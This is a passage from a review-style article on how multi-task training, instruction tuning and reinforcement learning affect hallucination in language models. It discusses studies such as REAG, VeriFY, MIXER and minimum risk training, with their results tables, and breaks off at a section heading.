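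One test sentence reports that the authorities denied neo-Nazi groups permission to demonstrate in the Austrian capital. The ordinary model summarised it as "neo-nazi group to stage demonstration in vienna", which contradicts the source. Training on summaries alone does little to prevent this mistake. Most of the words in a summary are names and topics, so a model can reach a fairly low loss by getting those right, even if its encoder barely represents "denied".

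Suppose, to invent an example, that the entailment data include the pair "The council refused the club permission to march" and "The club will march", labelled as a contradiction. The shared encoder turns the two sentences into vectors u and v. A small classifier receives u, v, their product and their absolute difference. If the encoder produced almost the same vector for a refusal as for a permission, the classifier couldn't distinguish a contradiction from an entailment, and the loss would stay high. Training therefore pushes the encoder to represent the refusal. The vectors it passes to the summary decoder for the Austrian sentence should then contain that sentence's refusal too.

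The full system wrote "austrian authorities deny neo-nazi demonstration", which is correct. But the classifier receives only the sentence pairs, so the multi-task training never checks a summary against its source, and the benefit has to come through the shared encoder.

The system that wrote the correct summary was also trained in another way. Li and colleagues sampled altered versions of the reference summaries, favoured those that an entailment model rated as following from the source, and trained the decoder to imitate them. This method uses a reward, so it is partway between imitation and reinforcement learning. The improvement in this example could have come from either the second task or this training.

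Their main automatic measure was ROUGE, which counts the words or word sequences that a summary shares with the reference. Like BLEU, it can favour a false output. In the Austrian example, the reference was "vienna police deny neo-nazi groups permission to stage downtown". It contains four of the seven words in the false summary but only two of the five in the correct one. On ROUGE-1, which counts single words, the false summary scores about 0.50 and the correct one about 0.29.

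ROUGE-2, which counts pairs of neighbouring words, rose from 22.28 to 23.87 with the entailment task alone and to 24.12 with the reward training as well. *Towards Improving Abstractive Summarization via Entailment Generation*, by Pasunuru, Guo and Bansal, describes an earlier system that shared the decoder instead and learned to write sentences that follow from a given sentence rather than to classify sentence pairs. That design reached 22.91 in the comparison by Li and colleagues, so the choice of which part to share made more difference than whether there was an extra task.

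They also used an entailment model to score how well each summary followed from its source. The average was 0.46 for the ordinary model, 0.63 for the model with both entailment methods, and 0.72 for the reference summaries. This score is closer to a measure of faithfulness, but the scorer seems to be the same model that supplied the reward. If so, the system was trained directly to raise this score. The full system also used fewer words that weren't in the source, and a summary that copies more has fewer chances to introduce errors.

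### Rationale extraction in question answering

In *Addressing Semantic Drift in Generative Question Answering with Auxiliary Extraction*, Li, Bi and colleagues (2021) jointly trained a model called REAG to write an answer and to find the rationale, the part of the passage that supports the answer. They started from PALM, a pre-trained encoder–decoder model, and used about 150,000 question–answer pairs from MS MARCO, a Microsoft dataset.

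A program labelled the rationales automatically. For each question, it found the stretch of the passage that best matched the reference answer and labelled its words 1 and all others 0. The encoder learned to predict these labels, and the decoder wrote the answer from the same encoder vectors. The total loss was the answer loss plus β times the rationale loss. β shrank steadily during training, so training focused first on finding evidence and later on writing answers.

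One passage gave the sales tax rate as 7.625% in Modesto and 8% in California. When asked for California's rate, PALM answered 7.625%, an intrinsic hallucination that copied a real number from the wrong part of the passage. REAG marked the words about California and answered 8%.

REAG raised ROUGE-L, which measures the longest matching sequence of words, from 69.87 to 70.98. With a fixed β the score was 70.45, so about half the gain depended on the β schedule. Li, Bi and colleagues report a lower REAG score, 70.31, in the table accompanying their human evaluation and do not explain the difference.

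Researchers have continued to use this design. *Enhancing Pre-Trained Generative Language Models with Question Attended Span Extraction* (Ai, Hui and colleagues, 2024) added a similar extraction module to generative models and matched or beat the best earlier results on several datasets. The answers in this task are pieces of the passage, so these results don't show that a model hallucinates less when it writes freely.

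### What human judges found

Three of the four studies included a human judgement that bears on faithfulness.

| Study | What the judges counted | Outputs per system | Baseline | With added training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues | Additions (repeated or useless text) | 100 | 6 | 1 |
| Weng and colleagues | Passages missing or wrongly translated | 100 | 59 | 46 |
| Li, Zhu and colleagues | Summaries with no wrong information | 500 | 69.4% | 74.2% |
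| Li, Bi and colleagues | Answers that keep the correct meaning | 100 | 81.67% | 84.33% |

Every comparison favours the system with the added training, but each difference is small enough that it could be chance. For Weng and colleagues, a single professional translator did all the counting and found only seven additions across the two systems. If the systems were equally prone to additions, a split at least as uneven as six to one would occur about one time in eight. The question-answering percentages are consistent with an average over three judges, with 245 and 253 favourable verdicts out of 300, in which case the improvement is only eight verdicts.

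The summarisation result doesn't show how much the entailment task helped, because the judges never saw summaries from a system with the entailment task but not the reward training. The plain model produced correct summaries 60.6% of the time. Selective encoding, a change to the architecture that filters out minor information, added 8.8 points, giving the 69.4% used as the baseline. The entailment task and the reward training together added another 4.8 points.

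### More data, better supervision or regularisation?

If these gains are real, their cause determines which extra tasks are worth adding. Greater breadth of data, the cause suggested by the single-dataset claim, can't explain the improvements in three of the four studies, because those studies didn't add a dataset. Both translation teams could derive their alignments from the sentence pairs the model was already training on, and the rationale labels came from MS MARCO itself.

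The extra task might instead supply better supervision. A reference answer shows the model what to write, while an alignment or a rationale also shows it which part of the source to use. Or the task might act as regularisation, discouraging the model from fitting the quirks of its training examples. In that case the content of the task might hardly matter, since any extra demand on the shared parameters could help. Ji and colleagues mention reduced overfitting as an advantage of multi-task learning.

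Guo, Pasunuru and Bansal (2018), in *Soft Layer-Specific Multi-Task Summarization with Entailment and Question Generation*, tried to separate the effect of the data from that of the task. They trained a summariser together with two auxiliary tasks, writing sentences that follow from a given sentence and writing questions about a passage. For comparison, they gave an ordinary summariser word embeddings, the vectors that represent individual words, trained on the auxiliary datasets. The multi-task models did significantly better, and Guo et al. concluded that "merely adding more data is not enough". This is useful evidence against the breadth explanation, but the control is weak because word embeddings can transfer what single words mean but little of what a model might learn from whole sentences.

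Their study also measured hallucination more directly than ROUGE does, by counting the names in each summary that didn't appear in the article. Adding the entailment task reduced this count by 17.2%. But the average probability that a summary sentence followed from the article, according to an entailment classifier, rose only from 0.907 to 0.912.

Guo and colleagues trained models on CNN/DailyMail, a news dataset, and also tested them on another set of news summaries. The multi-task model's advantage on ROUGE-1 was 0.25 points on CNN/DailyMail and 0.77 points on the other set. The larger advantage is consistent with extra tasks making a model less dependent on its main dataset, but regularisation could explain it just as well as the breadth of the training. ROUGE-1 also measures word overlap rather than hallucination.

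The best evidence that regularisation doesn't explain the whole gain is a footnote by Weng and colleagues. Hiding the source words that the model had mistranslated raised BLEU by 0.63, but they report that hiding random words didn't work well. If any additional demand on the encoder were enough, hiding random words should have helped too. However, they give no figures for the random-word experiment. Hiding mistranslated words also gives the model extra practice on its own mistakes, which might help even without a new task.

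Better supervision is the most plausible explanation for the translation and question-answering gains, but it doesn't always improve the output. Garg and colleagues gave their model accurate information about the source. One attention head learned it well, but the other heads could still attend elsewhere, and the translations scored no better.

No ablation in these studies separates the three explanations. Researchers could start by training one summariser with the correct entailment labels and another with the same sentences but shuffled labels. Both would see equally varied text and have an extra task to fit, so any advantage from the correct labels would have to come from the entailment information in them. Human judges would then need to check the summaries for unsupported statements, because a difference in ROUGE wouldn't show whether hallucination had fallen.

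### When an added task makes the main one worse

Ji and colleagues warn that the choice of tasks is crucial and that training on several at once creates new design and optimisation problems. One sensible approach is to choose tasks that address a known error. *Ask To The Point* (2023) describes a question-writing system whose designers added question paraphrasing and question answering as training tasks because its questions tended to drift in meaning.

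Even a well-chosen task can do harm if it shares the wrong part of the network. Guo and colleagues used an encoder and a decoder with two layers each. In their best system, the three tasks shared the attention mechanism and the layers furthest from the words, which deal mainly with meaning. In another version they shared the attention mechanism and the layers closest to the words, which deal more with word structure. The results on CNN/DailyMail were:

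| | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation alone | 39.56 | 17.52 | 36.36 |
| Three tasks, sharing layers far from the words | 39.81 | 17.64 | 36.54 |
| Three tasks, sharing layers close to the words | 39.32 | 17.36 | 36.11 |

Both multi-task systems used the same tasks and data, but the summariser that shared the layers close to the words did worse than one with no added tasks. This is probably because the datasets differ in their wording, so training on the auxiliary tasks made the shared layers less suited to news articles. The drop is small, and Guo and colleagues tested this summariser's results for significance only against their best system, not against the one with no added tasks. They also found that an untrained auxiliary model could pull the shared parameters towards its own random starting values, so they trained each model most of the way on its own task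 before combining them.

Adding another suitable task didn't always help either. On Gigaword, the summariser did better with both entailment and question generation than with either one, scoring 35.98 on ROUGE-1 compared with 35.45 for entailment alone. On CNN/DailyMail, adding question generation to entailment left the score almost unchanged, at 39.81 instead of 39.84.

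## Does training on many tasks make today's models more factual?

Almost every chatbot is now a multi-task system. After pre-training, developers fine-tune the model on a large collection of tasks written as instructions, such as "Translate this sentence" or "Summarise this article". This supervised fine-tuning, called instruction tuning, covers far more tasks than the early multi-task systems were trained on.

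These models still hallucinate often, so training on a wide range of tasks is not enough to prevent hallucination. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, tested eight instruction-tuned models on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Google's Gemma-3-12B answered 23.1% of the questions incorrectly and abstained on only 0.1%. On HotpotQA, where a question usually requires more than one fact, it answered 62.1% incorrectly.

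### What instruction tuning does to hallucination

Two projects from 2021, FLAN and T0, made instruction tuning popular. *Omni-Thinker* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites T0 as early evidence that multi-task training helps a model with tasks it wasn't trained on. The FLAN paper, *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), tested how this benefit depends on the number of tasks. The researchers held back three groups of tasks: entailment, commonsense reasoning and factual questions without a source text. They trained models on one to seven other groups. Average performance on the held-back groups rose with each group added except sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative).

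This average combines factual questions with two kinds of reasoning, and it doesn't separate false answers from abstentions. We found no ablation that varies the number of tasks and counts the resulting false statements.

The closest study is *The Dawn After the Dark* (2024), which varied the datasets instead. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on FLAN's conventional tasks, ShareGPT's everyday conversations with a chatbot, Self-Instruct's machine-written instructions, and mixtures of these. They took 40,000 examples from each dataset and tested the models on questions from five domains, including finance and science. The table shows two hallucination rates, averaged over the five domains: the share of answers with at least one false statement, and the share of statements within an answer that are false.

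| Training data | Answers with a false statement | False statements |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN | 64.1% | 28.7% |
| ShareGPT | 61.1% | 22.9% |
| Self-Instruct | 63.0% | 27.7% |
| ShareGPT and Self-Instruct | 60.1% | 24.7% |
| All three | 60.4% | 25.2% |

Mixing datasets only slightly reduced the share of answers with a false statement, and even that reduction may not come from variety, since the mixtures presumably also contained more examples. In every domain, the share of statements that were false was higher with all three datasets than with ShareGPT alone. FLAN, the dataset built from conventional tasks, did worst on both measures. The researchers suggest that its examples mainly teach the format of a task, but they did not test this.

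Another comparison in the same study is more favourable to variety. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite the Self-Instruct examples to cover 293 topics, keeping the total at 40,000. Both hallucination rates fell in all five domains, and the average share of false statements dropped from 27.7% to 24.5%. ChatGPT may also have improved the quality of the examples, so variety of topics isn't the only possible cause. Choosing examples by difficulty had a much larger effect on the share of answers with a false statement. When the researchers removed the easiest and hardest instructions from a larger pool, again keeping 40,000, that share fell to 49.5%, compared with 60.9% for the version with more topics.

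Instruction tuning can make a model more or less factual. *The Hallucinations Leaderboard* (2024) used an automatic factuality score for summaries of XSum articles. Instruction-tuned Llama models scored lower than versions that were only pre-trained, while instruction-tuned Mistral and Falcon models scored higher. The paper left this score out of its main results because the score also ranked a larger Llama model below a smaller one, which its other results did not support. On the medical tests in *Med-HALT* (2023), models were worse at controlling hallucination after instruction tuning and RLHF, especially models based on Llama.

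*A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (2024) gives some direct support for the single-dataset claim. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on one dataset of 15,000 instructions and traced its hallucinations to particular training examples. The model had reused words from examples on similar subjects in answers where those words were wrong. A second dataset might dilute this influence, but it would also contain details that the model could reuse.

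### Training on an artificial task

Training directly against hallucination is difficult because it requires finding the false statements. If a model invents a financial term in a meeting summary, a simple program won't detect it, and checking by people or large models is slow. Jones, Palangi and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Language Models to Hallucinate Less with Synthetic Tasks*, avoided this problem by training on an artificial task whose errors a program can find immediately.

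Jones and colleagues gave two models, Vicuna and Orca, lists of random names with instructions such as "List the first 5 names where the first name starts with E". Any name in an answer that isn't on the list is a hallucination. Before training, the models gave exactly the right answer less than 1% of the time, and fewer than 17% of their answers used only names on the list. The researchers generated 100,000 examples and trained the models to produce the single correct answer to each.

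Jones and colleagues compared two ways of training. One was ordinary fine-tuning of all the model's parameters. The other kept those parameters fixed and changed only the system message, the general instructions that come before a user's request. They placed extra vectors, which correspond to no words, alongside the vectors for the message's words, and adjusted only the extra ones. They hoped this would teach a general instruction to stick to the source.

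Some versions also included 50,000 reference prompts, most of them questions about short passages. Training penalised the model for changing its original answers to these prompts, much as the KL penalty does in reinforcement learning. The total loss gave the names task and the reference prompts equal weight.

The models then performed three realistic tasks: answering search queries from retrieved passages, summarising meetings, and writing clinical reports from doctor-patient conversations. GPT-4 checked the outputs, and an output counted as hallucinated if it contained any unsupported information. The table shows the share of all outputs that were hallucinated, averaged over the three tasks.

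| What was trained | Training data | Orca | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 25.8% | 35.9% |
| All parameters | Names | 31.3% | 58.2% |
| All parameters | Names and reference prompts | 31.5% | 33.7% |
| System message | Names | 23.6% | 48.3% |
| System message | Names and reference prompts | 18.3% | 33.4% |

The best version reduced hallucination in both models, so practice with lists of names can help with quite different tasks. But most of Orca's improvement came from clinical reports, where its hallucination rate fell from 47.0% to 28.6%. Its rates on the other two tasks fell by about two points each, close to the margin of error. Vicuna's rate on meeting summaries rose slightly, from 31.4% to 33.3%.

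A model can also avoid unsupported details by including fewer details of any kind. Jones and colleagues checked for this in the clinical reports by counting medical terms and other entities. Orca's supported entities fell only slightly, from 17.2 to 16.9 per report, while its unsupported ones fell from 9.9 to 8.0. Vicuna lost more of both, about 15% of its supported entities and 32% of its unsupported ones.

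The results for Vicuna are good evidence that a single narrow dataset can cause hallucination. Fine-tuning all its parameters on names alone raised its hallucination rate by more than 22 points, and adding the reference prompts removed the whole increase. Jones and colleagues also found a shortcut that may have contributed. Correct answers in the names task never contain a line break, so a model can learn to avoid line breaks, which might make it stop a report just before a list. Line breaks became rarer after training on names, and the reference prompts restored many of them. However, the reference prompts kept the model close to its original behaviour without teaching it new answers, and they did not help Orca when all its parameters were trained.

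### Training a model to question its answers

Altinisik and colleagues trained models to check their own answers for signs of error. Their method, VeriFY, combines several small tasks in one training example: answering a question, asking a related one, judging whether the answers agree, and deciding whether to abstain.

In one training example, the model had to name the US president when the first Peanuts cartoon appeared, and it answered Dwight D. Eisenhower. A larger model then supplied a checking question about who held office in the year the comic strip first appeared. The first model answered Harry S. Truman without seeing its earlier answer. Given this exchange, it answered the original question again, this time with Truman. The larger model judged the two answers to the original question inconsistent, so the example ends with a statement that the model doesn't know the answer. After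 fine-tuning on many such examples, a model writes all these steps itself before answering the user.

Truman is correct, so this example teaches the model to abstain even though it found the right answer. Altinisik and colleagues also kept only examples in which the first answer was correct and the second agreed, or the first was wrong and the second disagreed. They discarded cases in which the model repeated the same mistake. A consistency check can't catch those errors, and they will still occur when people use the trained model.

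Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the Peanuts example would also raise the probability of "Eisenhower", the very error the example is supposed to expose. To prevent this, Altinisik and colleagues used loss masking, which leaves false answers out of the loss:

L = −Σⱼ (1 − Hⱼ) · log p(sⱼ | x, s₁ … sⱼ₋₁)

Here x is the question, sⱼ is the j-th step of the example, and Hⱼ is 1 if that step contains a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. The Eisenhower step has an H of 1, so it adds nothing to the loss, but later steps still receive it as input. The model therefore learns to respond to the mistake without learning to make it. A stricter version, span masking, drops every step up to and including the last one with a wrong answer.

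The results for Gemma-2-9B on TriviaQA show each version's effect as a share of all questions. "Lost answers" are questions that the original model got right but the trained model declined to answer. For comparison, Altinisik and colleagues also fine-tuned the model simply to refuse the questions it had got wrong.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Lost answers | Other abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
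| None | 77.0% | 22.0% | – | 0.9% |
| Simple refusal | 64.3% | 6.9% | 13.4% | 15.4% |
| VeriFY, no masking | 70.5% | 6.6% | 8.0% | 14.9% |
| VeriFY, wrong steps masked | 74.3% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 11.2% |
| VeriFY, span masking | 74.7% | 10.0% | 4.5% | 10.8% |

VeriFY kept many more correct answers than simple refusal did. However, in five of the eight models, including this one, the version without masking gave fewer wrong answers than either masked version. It also abstained too often, so masking seems to help mainly by keeping more of the model's correct answers.

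Altinisik and colleagues report that VeriFY reduced hallucination by 9.7% to 53.3% across models and lowered recall by 0.4% to 5.7%. Recall is the number of correct answers divided by the sum of correct and lost answers. Their detailed TriviaQA results don't match these ranges and show larger drops in both hallucination and recall. The masked versions gave 32% to 76% fewer wrong answers than the original models, and their recall was between 85% and 94%, a loss of 6% to 15%.

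All the training questions came from TriviaQA, so the results on other datasets are relevant to the single-dataset claim. On HotpotQA, the version of Gemma-2-9B with wrong steps masked gave wrong answers to 23.7% of questions, down from 46.7%, while its correct answers fell from 37.0% to 30.2%. Llama-3.1-8B benefited much less. Its wrong answers fell from 32.4% to 30.2% and its correct ones from 32.2% to 30.4%, which is little better than abstaining at random.

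A model that learns to check its answers on questions from one source can therefore also do so on questions from another, though how well this works depends on the model. All the test sets consisted of factual questions with short answers, so this shows transfer only between similar kinds of questions. Altinisik and colleagues did not train a model on several sources for comparison.

Which model produced the training examples mattered more. Qwen2.5-3B learned to abstain when trained on examples built from its own answers, but when trained on examples from Gemma-2-2B, it abstained on only 4.0% of TriviaQA questions, the same rate as before training. The Gemma examples presumably show what Gemma doesn't know, which is of little use to a model that knows different things.

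Variety within the training examples also helped up to a point. Altinisik and colleagues devised nine kinds of question for checking a model's answers. If a model has answered that Toronto is the capital of Canada, one kind of question is which country has Toronto as its capital, and another is where an official source would confirm the answer. Combining up to four kinds improved the balance between correct answers and abstentions, but adding more made it slightly worse.

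### Combining short questions and long answers

VeriFY trains models by imitation. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead combines the two proposed remedies, reinforcement learning and multi-task training. It uses a form of GRPO to train Xiaomi's MiMo-7B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B on three question formats.

The first format consisted of trivia and mathematics questions with short answers, and a quarter of the mathematics questions were unanswerable. In the second, the model had to write a long answer about a web document of 32,000 to 80,000 characters. The third also required a long answer, but the model had to rely on its own knowledge instead of a document. For this format, Wang and colleagues took trivia questions that MiMo had answered correctly in some but not all of eight attempts and made them open-ended.

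For a short question, the reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for an abstention, 0 for a wrong answer and −0.2 for an answer in an unreadable format. Both long formats used the same formula:

reward = C − 0.2F − 0.2D

Another language model set the three values. It checked each claim in the answer against a reference text. The model in training could see this text only in the second format. C was 1 if the text supported every claim and 0 otherwise. F was 1 if the answer was repetitive or garbled and 0 otherwise. D was 0 for a rich answer, 0.5 for an answer with some extra detail and 1 for a bare one.

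On short questions, both models gave far fewer wrong answers. Qwen3-4B's wrong answers on TriviaQA fell from 65.9% to 28.9% of all questions, while its correct answers rose from 33.7% to 45.4%. On SimpleQA, a harder factual test, its wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 13.0%, but its correct answers also fell, from 2.7% to 1.8%, so it improved only by abstaining more often. These figures are for the version Wang and colleagues preferred, in which the judge also checked a summary of the model's reasoning.

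The long answers became more accurate and much shorter. Multiplying the average number of claims by the share that were correct gives the number of correct claims in an average answer, and the remaining claims are incorrect. FACTS Grounding gives the model a document to answer from, while FActScore and LongFact don't.

| Model and test | Correct claims, before → after | Incorrect claims, before → after |
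|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B, FACTS Grounding | 12.1 → 5.1 | 2.1 → 0.3 |
| MiMo-7B, FActScore | 3.8 → 3.1 | 15.9 → 8.2 |
| MiMo-7B, LongFact | 19.7 → 14.5 | 3.6 → 1.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, FACTS Grounding | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, FActScore | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, LongFact | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |

Qwen3-4B improved on FActScore, making more correct claims and far fewer incorrect ones. On FACTS Grounding, MiMo made about two fewer unsupported claims per answer, but also seven fewer supported ones.

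The answers shrank because the model can earn a higher expected reward by making fewer claims. Suppose each claim has a 95% chance of being supported, independently of the others. A rich answer with 20 claims has about a 36% chance of containing no error, so its expected reward is 0.36. A bare answer with five claims has a 77% chance, so its expected reward is 0.57 even after the 0.2 penalty.

Wang and colleagues tried two alternatives to the penalty. One rewarded an answer only if a judge found it more informative than the original model's answer, but this did not make answers noticeably longer. The other compared the number of claims in an answer with the number in the original model's. This produced longer answers, but they were the least accurate on all three tests.

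The study also suggests that abstention can spread from one format to another. On FActScore, Qwen3-4B refused about 30% of the questions and MiMo about 20%. Wang and colleagues attribute these refusals to the training on short questions, but the long-answer reward may also have encouraged them, because the judge's instructions don't require support for disclaimers.

In a separate experiment, a model trained to abstain didn't keep doing so when the prompt changed slightly. Half the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" when a question was unanswerable, and the other half didn't. When Wang and colleagues tested the model without that instruction, its accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

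Reinforcement learning on all three formats reduced false answers, but there was no comparison with training on each format alone, so it is unclear whether practice on one format helped with another.

### Interference between tasks

Reinforcement learning on one task can also reduce accuracy on another. Li, Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, coding, general knowledge questions and creative writing. A program checked answers in the first three tasks, and a language model judged the writing. The table shows accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in subjects such as law, history and physics.

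| Training | Accuracy on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|
| None | 41.5% |
| Mathematics only | 37.9% |
| Coding only | 40.1% |
| Writing only | 42.0% |
| Knowledge questions only | 51.3% |
| All four, mixed together | 48.8% |
| All four, one after another | 52.2% |

Training on mathematics alone lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. Training on a mix of all four tasks raised accuracy, but by less than training on knowledge questions alone. Only training on the tasks in sequence did slightly better than training on knowledge questions alone. Li, Zhou and colleagues chose the order by measuring how much training on each task changed accuracy on the others. They put coding first, followed by mathematics, knowledge questions and writing, so that the skills a model loses most easily came late.

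These scores are not hallucination rates, because Li, Zhou and colleagues did not measure abstention or count false claims.

They attribute some of the interference to changes in how randomly the model chooses words. Training on mathematics or coding made its choices less random on every task, while training on writing made them more random. To test whether randomness could harm factual answers, they repeated the training on knowledge questions with a setting that made the model's choices more random. Its accuracy on MMLU-Pro was 13.9%, compared with 51.4% at the normal setting. Adding a task could therefore make a model less accurate even if the task taught it nothing false.

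## What can reinforcement learning correct that imitation cannot?

Researchers have given two main reasons why reinforcement learning should prevent hallucinations that imitation can't. The older one is exposure bias. Imitation trains a model only on correct text, so the model is never trained to continue from its own mistakes. The other is that people who write example answers can't tell which facts the model has already learned, so imitating them may teach it to guess. Experiments partly support both arguments, but they also show that reinforcement learning encourages guessing if the reward favours it, and that supervised fine-tuning can achieve some of the same benefits.

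### Errors that lead to more errors

Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, argue against training only on correct text. Once a model has written a wrong word, it is in a situation its training never covered, so its next word is more likely to be wrong too.

If a model gets 1% of words wrong while all the earlier words are correct, but 10% once it has made a mistake, it will make an average of about 0.36 mistakes in a 20-word sentence, compared with 0.20 if the error rate had stayed at 1%. In a 100-word answer, it will average about 4.3 mistakes instead of one.

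Ranzato and colleagues wanted to use reinforcement learning on the model's own complete outputs, rewarding each output by its BLEU or ROUGE score. This doesn't work from a random start, because an untrained model with a vocabulary of about 10,000 words almost never produces an output worth rewarding. Their method, MIXER, therefore begins with ordinary imitation. It then applies reinforcement learning to the last two or three words of each output, then to a few more, until it covers the whole output.

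"Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks" compared MIXER with a simpler remedy called Data as Demonstrator, which keeps the imitation objective but sometimes feeds the model its own previous word instead of the correct one.

| Training | Summaries (ROUGE-2) | Translations (BLEU) | Image captions (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 13.01 | 17.74 | 27.8 |
| Data as Demonstrator | 12.18 | 20.12 | 28.16 |
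| MIXER | 16.22 | 20.73 | 29.16 |

MIXER did best on all three tasks, but in translation Data as Demonstrator achieved about four-fifths of the gain without any reward. However, Data as Demonstrator can train the model on the wrong target word. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk", the next target word is "walk" again. Such errors may be why it did worse on summaries.

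None of these scores measures hallucination, and a reward for overlap doesn't guarantee a true summary. In one test article, the Greek prime minister warned that the country risked bankruptcy if it did not take radical measures. MIXER's summary began "greece does not take radical measures", which states his condition as fact. Rewarding a model for ROUGE also lowered its summaries' BLEU score to 5.80, from 8.16 with imitation alone.

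### Translation outside the training domain

If exposure bias causes hallucination, a reward on whole outputs should help most when the input is unlike the training data, because that is when a model's first words are most likely to be wrong. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, tested this by taking German–English systems trained on medical texts and having them translate sentences from software manuals and other IT texts, laws, the Koran and film subtitles.

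The systems first learned by imitation. Some then went through minimum risk training, which minimises

Σ P(ỹ | x) · Δ(ỹ, y)

Here x is the German sentence, y is the reference translation and ỹ is one of four translations sampled from the model. The penalty Δ is 1 minus the BLEU score of ỹ, using a version of BLEU suited to single sentences. P is the model's probability for ỹ, scaled so that the four probabilities add up to 1. Minimising the expected penalty is the same as maximising an expected reward, so this is a form of reinforcement learning.

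Two native German speakers judged 500 unfamiliar sentences for each system. They counted a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. Minimum risk training reduced the hallucination rate from 35% to 29%. In a second pair of systems, which used a standard technique to keep the model from becoming overconfident, it reduced the rate from 33% to 26%. Both reductions were statistically significant. On medical sentences, the rate after imitation was already only 1–2%, and minimum risk training didn't consistently improve BLEU.

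The hallucinations often sounded like patient leaflets. For a verse from the Koran about not listening to those who deny the truth, the imitation system wrote "Do not drive or use machines." After minimum risk training, it wrote "Do not apply to dleugner", a garbled attempt at the German word for deniers. The judges no longer counted this as a hallucination because it wasn't fluent enough. Some of the improvement therefore comes from translations that are still wrong but no longer plausible, so readers can at least tell that something is wrong.

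To find the mechanism, Wang and Sennrich also measured the probability that the imitation system gave to each word of the correct translation and of a random medical sentence of the same length. The correct translation had clearly higher probabilities for the first few words. After that, the probabilities were similar, so once the system had started on the wrong sentence, it was unlikely to return to the correct one. Minimum risk training widened the gap between the probabilities of the two sentences.

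This is good evidence that exposure bias contributes to hallucination, but most of the hallucinations remained. Reinforcement learning also isn't the only way to reduce exposure bias. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) describes what may be the simplest alternative, replacing some of the correct preceding words (10% in its experiments) with random ones during imitation.

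### Early rewards for consistency

BLEU and ROUGE reward similarity to the wording of a reference text, so designers began to reward agreement with the source more directly. The systems they built were for narrow tasks and are now mainly of historical interest, but later rewards use the same ideas.

Ji and colleagues describe a "slot consistency" reward for dialogue systems that must pass on particular details, such as a restaurant's name, area and price range. The reward function compares the details in the reply with the list the system received and penalises any that are missing or misplaced. This check is exact and takes little compute, but it works only when the source is already a list.

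*Improving Factual Consistency Between a Response and Persona Facts* (Mesgar, Simpson and Gurevych, 2020) used reinforcement learning to make chatbots' replies consistent with an assigned personality. An entailment model lowered the reward for replies that contradicted the assigned facts, such as a mention of "my dog" when the facts included "I have no pets". The reward also covered fluency and relevance, since a reply with no information about the speaker can't contradict those facts. In a human evaluation, more replies agreed with the persona than after supervised training alone.

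In *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Abstractive Summarization with Semantic-Driven Cloze Reward*, Huang, Wu and Wang (2020) used a fill-in-the-blank test to reward summaries. A question-answering model read the generated summary and tried to fill gaps in statements about who did what to whom. A summary that confused the winner of an election with the loser would lead the model to the wrong answer, even if it contained all the right names. Human judges found fewer faithfulness errors in the resulting summaries. However, the system also added a knowledge graph, a map of the people and events in the article, so the reward may not explain all of the improvement.

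In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (2023), Roit, Ferret and colleagues rewarded a summary according to how well it followed from the article. This reward doesn't depend on reference summaries, which can contain claims the article doesn't support. Human judges rated the resulting summaries as more faithful. But the easiest way to get a high score from an entailment model is to copy the article or leave things out, so the researchers had to balance faithfulness against how much the summaries rephrased and covered.

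### Why imitation might teach guessing

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who led the development of ChatGPT, made the argument about knowledge widely known. He presented it in a public lecture at Berkeley on April 19, 2023 (Berkeley News, *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*). The Decoder, a technology news site, summarised the talk.

Schulman assumes that a pre-trained model holds something like a graph of facts, and that fine-tuning on a small dataset mostly teaches it how to use them. Suppose the dataset includes a question about the genre of Star Wars, with the answer "Sci-Fi". If the model already holds this fact, it learns to answer questions from the facts it holds. Now suppose another example asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and the model has never encountered the answer, *Solo*. The answer is correct, but training on it can teach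 the model to respond to questions about unfamiliar films with a confident title.

The opposite mistake is to write "I don't know" in an example about something the model does know, which teaches the model to withhold knowledge. Gao (2021) had already argued more generally, in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, that a demonstrator who knows more than the model will make it overconfident, and one who knows less will make it underconfident. The people who write the examples can't avoid either mistake, because they don't know what the model knows. The same applies when a stronger model such as ChatGPT writes the examples.

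Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because the model supplies the answers. A title it invents is usually wrong and scores badly, while one it recalls scores well. The reward therefore depends on what the model knows, without anyone having to find that out beforehand. Schulman proposed using imitation to show the model how to express uncertainty and reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so.

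Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restates the argument and draws a stronger conclusion, that developers must use reinforcement learning if they want truthful answers. He limits this to questions that the model has to answer from memory. For tasks with a source text, such as summarising an article, he thinks imitation works well because the text contains everything the model needs. He also points out that a model that never says "I don't know" will never be rewarded for it, so some imitation has to come first.

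Some readers of Goldberg's post objected that fine-tuning normally changes all of a model's parameters, so the model might simply learn that the film is called *Solo*, as it would have in pre-training.

### Fine-tuning on facts the model doesn't know

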